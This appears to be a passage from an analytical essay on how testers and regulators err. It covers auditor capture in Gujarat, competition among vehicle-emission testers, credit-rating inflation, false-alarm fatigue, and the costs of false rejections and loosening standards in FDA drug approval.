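Auditors chosen by the plants left out about two thirds of the violations, while assigned auditors left out about one seventh. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Better auditors volunteering for the new scheme cannot explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Those firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant had not chosen them.

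About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors. This resembles the deterrence in Tetenov's model, except that the plants improved instead of staying away. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because plants responded to the cut-off the board enforced in practice, which was well above the one in the rules. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

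The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of the estimated effect, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts it nearly in half. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations. They also warn that a two-year trial may be too short because the engineers could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

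### What the remedy consisted of

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus as a package, and Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects. It therefore doesn't show what independent payment does by itself, although people often cite it as evidence for paying testers independently. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. However, every assigned auditor became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could account for the jump.

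Central payment probably would not have worked alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still gain by being known as lenient. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. And if the fee were too low to cover the measurements, even an honest auditor would be tempted to skip some. Duflo and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole package at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, though they describe the figures as far from definitive.

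The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy elsewhere. An engineer can take a comparable second reading from the same chimney ten days later. This is often impossible with AI models, and developers who judge their own models have not yet even chosen an outside auditor. Paying auditors independently also leaves other pressures in place, such as the deadlines that reviewers face at the US drug regulator.

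### Vehicle tests and nearby rivals

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Adjusted for a car's make, model, age, mileage and neighborhood, the pass rate was 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles.

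Because only 7 percent of cars failed, that effect means an extra rival turned slightly more than one failure in 100 into a pass. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that over the four years, competition produced at least 39,000 passes that local monopolies would not have given.

Garages had a clear motive to pass cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and a regular customer spends far more on repairs than on an $11 or $27 test. Drivers could also take a failed car to another garage, so the garages operated in parallel, in Sah and Stiglitz's sense.

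Nobody assigned rivals to garages at random, so areas with many garages might have higher pass rates for other reasons. Bennett and colleagues therefore compared customers and garages that should respond differently to competition. Owners of luxury cars are less inclined to switch garages, and the number of rivals made no detectable difference to their cars' pass rates. Garages in their first year, which most need customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

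Bennett and colleagues also examined fleet facilities, which test only the vehicles of their own organization, such as a police department or a utility, and have no customers to lose. As Bennett and colleagues expected, pass rates at these facilities did not rise with the number of garages nearby. But the rates should have stayed flat, and the estimates imply that they fell by about 0.8 percentage points per neighboring garage. Something other than competition may therefore affect test results in areas with many garages, and by more than the effect under study. Fleet facilities carried out only about one test in 200, so the decline may be peculiar to this small group. Bennett and colleagues say that their results are not definitively causal.

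### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Many pension funds are allowed to buy only bonds rated "investment grade", so for them the rating works as an acceptance test. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, but another agency, Fitch, grew quickly. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

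*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries in which Fitch grew by different amounts. As Fitch's market share rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings tracked bond prices less closely. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

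This is close to reinterpretation. The pension fund's rule still requires an "investment grade" rating, and the agency still uses the same letter grades, but weaker borrowers can now get them.

The main threat to the result is that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were already changing. Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in those industries, so default had not become harder to foresee. They also repeated the analysis using market shares projected from 1995 data, which later events could not have influenced. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled differently for unobserved industry features and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

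Newer work on the debt of national governments suggests that the effect of competition depends on the rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which uses data from 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained share. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient, and regulatory pressure made the agencies less prone to inflate ratings. Credit ratings are much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment that competition corrupts testers, because the corporate result is disputed and the government result varies by rival.

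### When people stop acting on alarms

A test can also become ineffective when the tester is honest, because people may stop responding to alarms if most of them turn out to be false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in US tornado records from 1986 to 2004, using regional differences in the share of warnings with no tornado. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal.

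This result depends heavily on other things being equal. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also have weaker houses or more storms at night, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences. Forecasters may also have a high rate of false alarms either because they set a low cut-off or because they are poor at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. The casualty figures do not distinguish between these causes.

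Even if the whole effect is real, it does not follow that forecasters should warn less often. Suppose they warn of 60 percent of tornadoes and half the residents take shelter when warned. The warnings then protect 30 percent of the people in a tornado's path. If a lower cut-off raises the share of tornadoes with a warning to 80 percent, it protects more people as long as over 37.5 percent of residents still respond. False alarms could put off up to a quarter of those who used to take shelter before the lower cut-off did net harm. (This leaves out the cost of sheltering for nothing.)

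Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied radar tracks around 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Forty-five percent were false, with rates from 28 to 58 percent across centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or answered them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

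This study's comparison between centers included only five facilities, according to the companion paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), so a moderate effect would be easy to miss.

Other aviation studies report higher rates of useless alerts but do not settle whether controllers start ignoring them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts at en-route centers were nuisances. They based this partly on whether and when controllers responded, so an alert that controllers wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African system over 11 months to be false. Such a high rate would strongly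 favor a cry-wolf effect, but two true alerts are too few to show whether controllers had begun to miss them.

The tornado and air traffic results can both be right. A controller can check an alert against a radar screen within seconds, but a resident who hears a siren usually can't check it and has to decide partly from how the last few warnings turned out. If this explains the difference, false rejections weaken a test's authority more when the people who must act on it cannot see the evidence.

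### Whether strictness itself makes testers bend

Most of the tests in this literature were not especially strict. In New York, 93 percent of cars passed. Gujarat used ordinary legal limits, with no margin added to fail clean plants, and applied the same limits to both groups of plants in the experiment. These studies therefore show what happens when the tested party chooses and pays the tester, or can easily go to another one, but they do not show that a rejection-biased criterion suffers more from this than a balanced one.

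A stricter cut-off may plausibly lead to more lenient testing, since it gives more customers a reason to look for a lenient tester and gives the tester a better excuse to oblige them.

New York's rules differ by model year, which allows a rough check. Because a mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, inspectors also check "readiness indicators", which reset when the codes are erased and are set again only after the car has been driven for a while. Inspectors had to fail a car from model years 1996 to 2000 if more than two indicators were unset, and a car from 2001 or later if more than one was. An unset indicator doesn't show that a car pollutes, since it can follow an honest repair or a dead battery. The rule for newer cars is thus a stricter default for unclear cases, and it presumably fails more clean cars.

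Pass rates rose with every model year except 2001, when they dropped sharply. But the tighter rule did not make inspectors more lenient under competition. Bennett and colleagues found that each additional rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of cars from 2001 onward. They attribute the difference to how hard each rule was to cheat. In a university test they cite, half of the failing cars could pass under the allowance of two after researchers erased their codes, and the allowance of one cut the scope for fraud by half.

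In this case, competition between garages had less effect under the stricter rule. But this was far from a clean experiment. Strictness and resistance to cheating changed together, and the comparison covers all the older and newer cars, not only those built just before and after the change. Newer cars fail less often anyway, so garages have fewer failures to hide.

Car manufacturers have also cheated on tests, but without the tester's help. Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was probably being tested and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that modeled both the strictness of emission standards and the intensity of competition among carmakers. In the models, fierce competition was linked to more cheating. But the standards were not assigned at random, so the models cannot isolate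 the effect of strictness as an experiment could.

Researchers have varied the cut-off directly for alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) reports laboratory experiments in which student pilots did a tracking task while an alarm warned them of nearby aircraft. When the researchers made false alarms more frequent, the pilots complied with the alarm less. Yet a setting with four false alarms for every missed conflict improved their performance, probably because they could trust that silence meant no conflict and concentrate on flying. The pilots had no money at stake and no rival alarm to switch to, so the experiments isolate how strictness affects a test's users but don't measure how it affects sellers.

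Researchers could isolate the second effect by repeating the Gujarat experiment with one change. They would let the plants choose and pay their auditors, randomly assign some plants a tighter limit, and have engineers check whether false reports became more common.

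## Estimates of what false rejections cost in drug approval

Economists and physicians have tried to estimate, mostly by studying the FDA, how much good rejected medicines would have done. Experiments on inspectors don't measure this benefit.

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States tests it in the laboratory and in animals, then gets permission from the Food and Drug Administration to test it in people. In the most important trials, researchers randomly give some patients the drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment. The usual cut-off is a one-sided significance level of 2.5 percent, so a drug with no effect would pass 2.5 percent of the time. Companies usually enroll enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80 percent chance of passing. Such a trial therefore rejects about 20 percent of effective drugs, which makes its false rejection rate about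 eight times its false acceptance rate.

Congress mostly hears about false acceptances, because their victims are easier to identify. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, said he could not find one congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, according to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay. (Seidman does mention that the agency may have approved one drug, L-dopa, partly because Congress took an interest.)

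In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the FDA gives too much weight to the harm it does by approving drugs and too little to the harm it does by refusing them, partly because it wants to avoid blame. The pressure to avoid blame is a good reason to suspect that the agency rejects too many drugs, but it doesn't show how large the excess is.

### The drug lag

The modern rules followed the thalidomide disaster, which the United States mostly escaped. Around 1960, the sedative caused severe birth defects in other countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the US market because its maker had not tested it adequately. About 20,000 Americans still received it as an experimental drug, and ten women who took it early in pregnancy had deformed babies.

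In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule under which an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Both changes shifted the process toward rejection. Paperwork also grew. One manufacturer submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and more than 72,000 for another in 1968.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. Britain had received more new drugs, and received them sooner, with little additional harm from side effects. The American delay became known as the "drug lag". Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being cautious.

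In 1973, FDA officials told a Senate subcommittee that Americans were not missing any valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". As Seidman notes, this claim is nearly a tautology, because the agency counts a drug as known to be safe and effective only once the evidence meets the agency's own standard. By that definition, it could hardly ever make a false rejection. A year later, the head of the FDA's drug bureau conceded that some drugs available only abroad offered modest gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience.

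Wardell's approach has the advantage of naming actual drugs, but it depends on how those drugs turn out. Two examples in the debate were practolol and oxprenolol, British heart drugs that some patients with asthma or heart failure could tolerate better than the American alternative. Doctors discovered other side effects only after the drugs went on sale in Britain.

Some of the lag also came from how the FDA applied its standard. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, and several of its staff told Seidman that one reviewer with the power to block approvals was responsible. An agency can fix that kind of delay by replacing the reviewer, without changing the cut-off.

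### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

In 1973, Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to value the overall effect of the 1962 law. He fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962, predicting the number of new drugs from the demand for medicine, and used it to forecast how many would have appeared without the law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that Peltzman estimated the law had cut new drugs from 41 a year to 16.

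Peltzman estimated that patients saved roughly $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because drug makers faced less competition. He compared the net loss to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions. He was much less sure about safety, but suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a somewhat higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major advances.

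The main weakness of Peltzman's estimate is that he blamed the law for the entire gap between his forecast and what happened. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes that his model left out. Companies may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, thalidomide could have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious without any new law, and better toxicology made testing more expensive.

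Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the 1962 law from other causes. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. They treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation and attributed only the additional American decline to the law. On that basis, the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3 over its first decade, which was more than a third of the total increase.

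This is better evidence than Peltzman's forecast. The estimate is probably too low, because Britain tightened its own rules somewhat in 1963 and British companies also developed drugs for the American market. But it rests on only two years of British data from before the law, and it measures the cost of a new drug, not how good the missing drugs would have been.

### Weighing the two errors by disease

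A newer approach is to calculate the significance level that would do patients the least harm. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, did this for each of 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer, the level was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, around ten times the conventional 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the conventional standard is too lax for that disease.

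The working paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, gives single figures of 27.9 and 1.2 percent and sets out the model in detail. Let q be the probability that the drug works, N the number of people with the disease, n the number of patients in each arm of the trial, and α and β the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The expected harm is

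(1 − q) × c₁ × (αN + n) + q × c₂ × N × (β + γn).

Here c₁ is the harm to each person who takes an ineffective drug with side effects, and c₂ is the harm to each person who goes without an effective one. The term γn is the harm from delay, which grows with the size of the trial because larger trials take longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ so that the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm does 4 percent as much harm as rejecting an effective drug. They looked for the trial size and significance level that together minimize expected harm.

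Both harms come from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States, on a scale where 0 means no loss of health and 1 means death. The average harm from medical treatment is 0.07, which they used as c₁ for every drug. For c₂ they used the severity of the disease, counting both deaths and disability:

| Disease | US cases | Severity | Patients in each arm | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
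| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 290,000 | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5.1 million | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one. Strict approval standards are usually justified by the opposite assumption, which holds for prostate cancer, where approving a useless drug is somewhat worse.

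The best level is above 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases, and people usually cite this work to show that the FDA is too strict. But the other five diseases, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease, account for about three quarters of all cases. Pancreatic cancer is an extreme example, since the median of the 25 levels is only 4.5 percent.

### How far the result depends on its inputs

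Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that every drug entering these trials has a 50 percent chance of working. If the chance for a pancreatic cancer drug were 60 percent, they report, the best level would be 51.2 percent. Putting other values into their equations shows that the result is just as sensitive in the other direction:

| Assumption about pancreatic cancer drugs | Best significance level |
|---|---|
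| As in the working paper | 27.9% |
| 35 percent chance that the drug works | 14.0% |
| 20 percent chance that it works | 7.0% |
| One effective drug for every 20 ineffective ones | 2.5% |
| An ineffective drug does three times as much harm | 8.9% |
| An effective drug relieves a tenth of the disease's burden | 3.6% |

If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, as in Bates and colleagues' example of bluffing companies, the conventional significance level is almost exactly right even for pancreatic cancer. A level of 27.9 percent would stop being the best if it attracted enough bad candidates.

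The last row of the table points to an odd feature of the model. It counts the harm of wrongly rejecting a drug as the whole burden of the disease, as if every effective drug were a cure. Yet the drug it is designed to detect improves the measured outcome by only an eighth of a standard deviation. If effective drugs relieve a tenth of the burden, the best level for prostate cancer also falls, to about 0.1 percent. The headline number therefore depends heavily on an assumption that readers could easily miss. This doesn't show that 2.5 percent is right, because a different estimate of the harm from delay could push the figures back up.

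Severity explains only part of the difference between the two cancers. The best pancreatic trial is less than half the size of the best prostate trial because each month of delay does more harm, and a smaller trial needs a higher significance level to avoid missing good drugs. If the pancreatic trial had 2,414 patients in each arm, the best significance level would be about 5 percent.

The comparison with 2.5 percent also assumes that approval depends on one trial. When the FDA requires two successful trials, the false acceptance rate is 0.0625 percent, which is stricter than the best level for each of the 25 diseases, including prostate cancer. The finding that the standard is too lax for some diseases therefore depends on how many trials the agency requires.

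Another way to set the weights is to ask patients. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices with different risks and benefits. For a trial with 600 patients in each arm, the best significance level was 3.2 percent, which gave an effective device an 83.2 percent chance of passing. Keeping to 2.5 percent would lower that chance to about 80 percent, or roughly three more false rejections for every 100 effective devices. For more cautious patients, the best level could be below 2.5 percent.

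Device manufacturers and the FDA each paid for part of the study. The manufacturers might have preferred a more dramatic result, which makes this one somewhat more believable. However, the study covers only one hypothetical device.

### What faster review gained

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees if it met targets for reviewing their applications faster. The law did not change the legal standard of evidence and mainly reduced the time drugs spent waiting, so it is useful for estimating the harm caused by delay.

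Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years. For that upper limit, they assumed that faster review caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

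The limit of 56,000 life-years lost may be too low. It equals 5,600 deaths if each takes ten years of life, and one popular drug with an underestimated risk could cause that many. The limit also leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on the market. The estimate of life-years gained is indirect, because Philipson and colleagues converted economic gains into equivalent years of life instead of counting patients saved. Even so, the losses would have to be more than three times the limit to cancel the lowest estimate of the gain.

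Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) observe in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that there is no agreed method for evaluating the FDA's own safety and effectiveness, although the agency demands rigorous evidence from others.

Generic drugs are a simpler case because doctors already know that the original medicine works. By 2015, the median generic application took 42 months to approve. Mulligan cites an FDA finding that a drug's only generic sold for 6 percent less than the brand, compared with 48 percent less when there were two. After Congress and the agency gave priority to competition in 2017, approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Retail drug prices, adjusted for inflation, had risen 3.7 percent over the previous two years and fell 1.5 percent over the next two. They then fell faster, by 5.1 percent, while approvals slowed to 61 a month, so approvals in the same period can't fully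 explain the change in prices.

Mulligan also argues that a full account has to include what people use while they wait. During the delay before the COVID-19 vaccines were approved, some people turned to unproven remedies that the FDA does not regulate.

### The information a strict standard produces

Defenders of strict approval reply that a drug is worth much less when nobody knows whether it works. Seidman argues that patients leave the choice of drug to doctors, who don't pay for it or suffer its side effects. Doctors learn little about a drug from their own patients without large controlled studies, so they rely on manufacturers, who gain from making their products look good. In Latin America, where regulation was looser, drug companies made broader claims than in the United States and disclosed fewer hazards.

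If half of all candidate drugs work, 97 percent of those approved under the conventional test are effective. The working paper's best test for pancreatic cancer passes 98.8 percent of effective drugs and 27.9 percent of ineffective ones, which lowers that share to 78 percent. If only a fifth of candidates work, the shares are 89 percent under the conventional test and 47 percent under the pancreatic cancer test, so a drug approved under the latter is more likely than not to be ineffective. The model by Montazerhodjat and Lo includes the side effects of an ineffective drug but not the patient's lost chance to take a better one.

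Peltzman thought that doctors chose drugs well enough without the efficacy rule. He argued that if exaggerated claims had led them to buy useless drugs, sales should have dropped as doctors gained experience, but demand for new drugs changed little over four years. He also cited reviews in which experts rated fewer than 10 percent of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962. The reviews are stronger evidence than the sales, because steady sales could equally mean that doctors never found out which drugs were useless, as we would expect from Seidman's account.

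The information argument supports requiring good trials more clearly than any particular cut-off. Doctors can learn a lot from a large trial even if the agency then approves the drug at a 10 percent significance level, provided that they see the results and act on them. The argument is weak for generics, which need no new proof that the medicine works. Wardell suggested a compromise: the FDA would release drugs earlier, but only to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor the effects.

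### Drugs that nobody developed

All these estimates are weakest for drugs that companies abandoned or never started. At the 1973 hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans were missing, and told him that without one he had no case. Peltzman replied that his analysis depended as much on drugs that the law had prevented anyone from developing, and which therefore had no names.

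Companies introduced 233 new chemical compounds in the United States from 1957 to 1961 and 76 from 1967 to 1971, according to Grabowski and colleagues. These counts don't measure how much the missing compounds would have helped patients. Patients lost little if most were minor variations on existing drugs, but a few could have been major advances. The loss may be worst for rare diseases, where a company has too few customers to recover the cost of the required trials.

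Calculations of the best significance level leave out the loss of useful drugs that were never developed, because they begin with a drug that is ready for testing. Philipson and colleagues' comparison of life-years starts even later, with drugs that companies had already submitted. Strict rules presumably also discouraged companies from developing useless or harmful drugs, and these too have left no record. An economist who worked for a government review panel in the 1970s concluded that the available evidence did not firmly establish whether the 1962 law had helped or hurt consumers overall.

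## How drug approval standards loosened

The FDA now accepts less evidence for a new drug than it did in the decades after the 1962 law. Congress and the agency may have corrected a standard that kept too many good drugs from patients. Or companies, patient groups and politicians may have gradually weakened a standard that was working. We would expect fewer trials per drug in either case, so the decline in trials isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

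### How many trials the law requires

The 1962 law requires proof of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", meaning trials with a comparison group and precautions against bias. The law gives no number, but "investigations" is plural, and the FDA usually expected at least two pivotal trials, the ones its reviewers rely on most.

In 1997, Congress openly changed the criterion by letting the FDA accept one such trial plus "confirmatory evidence". The law's wording hasn't changed since, so any later change in when one trial is enough comes from reinterpreting it. The FDA explained its interpretation in guidance in 1998 and in drafts in 2019, 2023 and 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*.

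When approval requires two successful trials, a drug must pass both, just as a project in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy must pass every reviewer. At the usual error rates, dropping the second trial cuts false rejections from 36 percent of effective drugs to 20 percent, but it lets through 40 times as many ineffective drugs. If half of all candidates work, this matters little, because the share of approved drugs that are effective falls only from 99.9 percent to 97 percent. If there are 20 ineffective candidates for every effective one, that share falls from 98 percent to 62 percent.

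### Where the second trial disappeared

Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, report that the share of new approvals with at least two pivotal trials fell from 80.6 percent in 1995–1997 to 52.8 percent in 2015–2017. The median number of patients studied per approval barely changed.

*Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) gives the same percentages, apparently for the same 230 approvals, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. But it separates out drugs that went through a special program, such as Priority Review or Fast Track, for drugs that address unmet needs in serious conditions.

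| | 1995–1997 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approvals in a special program | 26% | 59% |
| At least two pivotal trials, special program | 75.0% | 38.1% |
| At least two pivotal trials, no special program | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| Median patients, special program | 618 | 404 |
| Median patients, no special program | 805 | 1,740 |

For drugs outside the special programs, the drop in two-trial approvals was small enough to be due to chance, while the number of patients more than doubled and trials grew longer, so the standard arguably became tougher. A correction should look like this, because false rejections do the most harm when patients are very ill and have no alternative.

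However, the growth of the programs alone would have lowered the overall two-trial share only from 81 percent to 78 percent if each group had kept its 1990s rate. The share fell to 53 percent because the FDA also accepted single trials much more readily within the programs. Darrow and colleagues found that by 2018, 81 percent of new drugs used at least one expedited program. An exception that covers four drugs in five looks like erosion of the standard, though companies had also turned toward cancer and rare diseases, where more drugs may deserve the exception.

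The decline has continued. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that 59 percent of new drugs approved in 2016 had three or more supporting trials. By 2024 only 6 percent did, and 69 percent had just one. They counted trials differently from Zhang and colleagues, so the two series can't be joined into one. Their yearly averages look unreliable, because they report that a single drug with nine trials raised the 2023 average from 1.85 to 2.49, too big a jump for one drug among the dozens approved that year.

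People who blame pressure for the looser standards often point to industry funding. Industry paid 27 percent of the FDA's scientific review budgets for branded and generic drugs in 1993 and 75 percent in 2017, according to ProPublica's *FDA repays industry by rushing risky drugs to market*. This gives the agency a reason to keep companies content. The incentive is weaker than the one in Gujarat, where plants could choose a lenient auditor, because a drug company can't take its application to a different agency.

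### Approval before confirmation

Accelerated approval, which began in 1992, lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. The company runs a trial that measures a surrogate, such as tumor shrinkage, which doctors can observe sooner than survival. If the FDA judges that the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, it approves the drug on condition that the company carries out a confirmatory trial. The drug receives regular approval if that trial succeeds, and the FDA can withdraw it if the trial fails.

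The FDA can tolerate more false acceptances at first because it expects to catch them in later trials. But once a drug is on sale, the company has little reason to finish its trial quickly, since it is less likely to lose the approval over an unfinished trial than a failed one.

The confirmatory trials have often run late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 applications with accelerated approval had incomplete confirmatory trials. About a third of the 104 were past their planned completion date. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

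In a 2024 study in JAMA, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for only 20. The FDA gave regular approval to 29, so at least nine got it without such a result. Some failures are to be expected in a program that accepts more risk for dying patients. Regular approval without a demonstrated benefit is harder to defend as a correction to overly strict standards, because by then the agency has had time to find out whether the drug helps patients.

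### Aducanumab

Biogen tested aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, in two identical trials and stopped both in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. When Biogen later analyzed more data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent less than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. Agency staff said at the meeting that they were not using the drug's effect on amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain, as a surrogate for benefit to patients. Seven months later, the FDA granted accelerated approval on the basis of that effect, and three of the advisers resigned.

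This was an unusually clear case of reinterpretation. The law and the trials were the same. The data had not convinced the advisers that the drug slowed decline, but they became sufficient when the question was whether it removed plaque.

An investigation by two committees of the House of Representatives found in December 2022 that the approval was "rife with irregularities". FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisers, and had failed to keep proper records of some contacts. They had reviewed the drug for regular approval for about nine months before changing course. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had by then limited coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug worked.

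Later evidence gives the surrogate some support. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a large trial and won regular approval in 2023. But the FDA did not have that result in 2021, and even if the surrogate was defensible, that doesn't excuse the agency for adopting it only after the ordinary route to approval had run into trouble.

The FDA has approved other drugs besides aducanumab on disputed evidence. Johnston and colleagues examined 210 drugs approved from 2018 to 2021 and found that some had missed a main goal of their trials, according to RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals. Other evidence was persuasive for some of these drugs but less clear for others. A separate survey of 912 applications, cited in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* by Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, found that some drugs won approval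 on a later review, without new evidence, because the agency had reinterpreted the old evidence.

### Decisions made just before a deadline

The fees that companies began paying in 1992 came with review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on a drug's label, compared with 3 percent of all other approved drugs.

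The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15 percent of 88 drugs and 5 percent of 226. Those are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few warnings can change the rates noticeably. The first group's rate is now three times the second's, down from nearly five times, but chance alone would rarely produce even this smaller gap.

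*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions clustered before deadlines. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed that paper's link between deadlines and safety. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also responded to the 2008 study, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

The pile-up of approvals near the deadline doesn't by itself show that reviewers rushed. A drug with worrying side effects takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to need a warning later. Drugs approved just after a deadline would be a better comparison than all other drugs, since many of them presumably raised the same difficulties.

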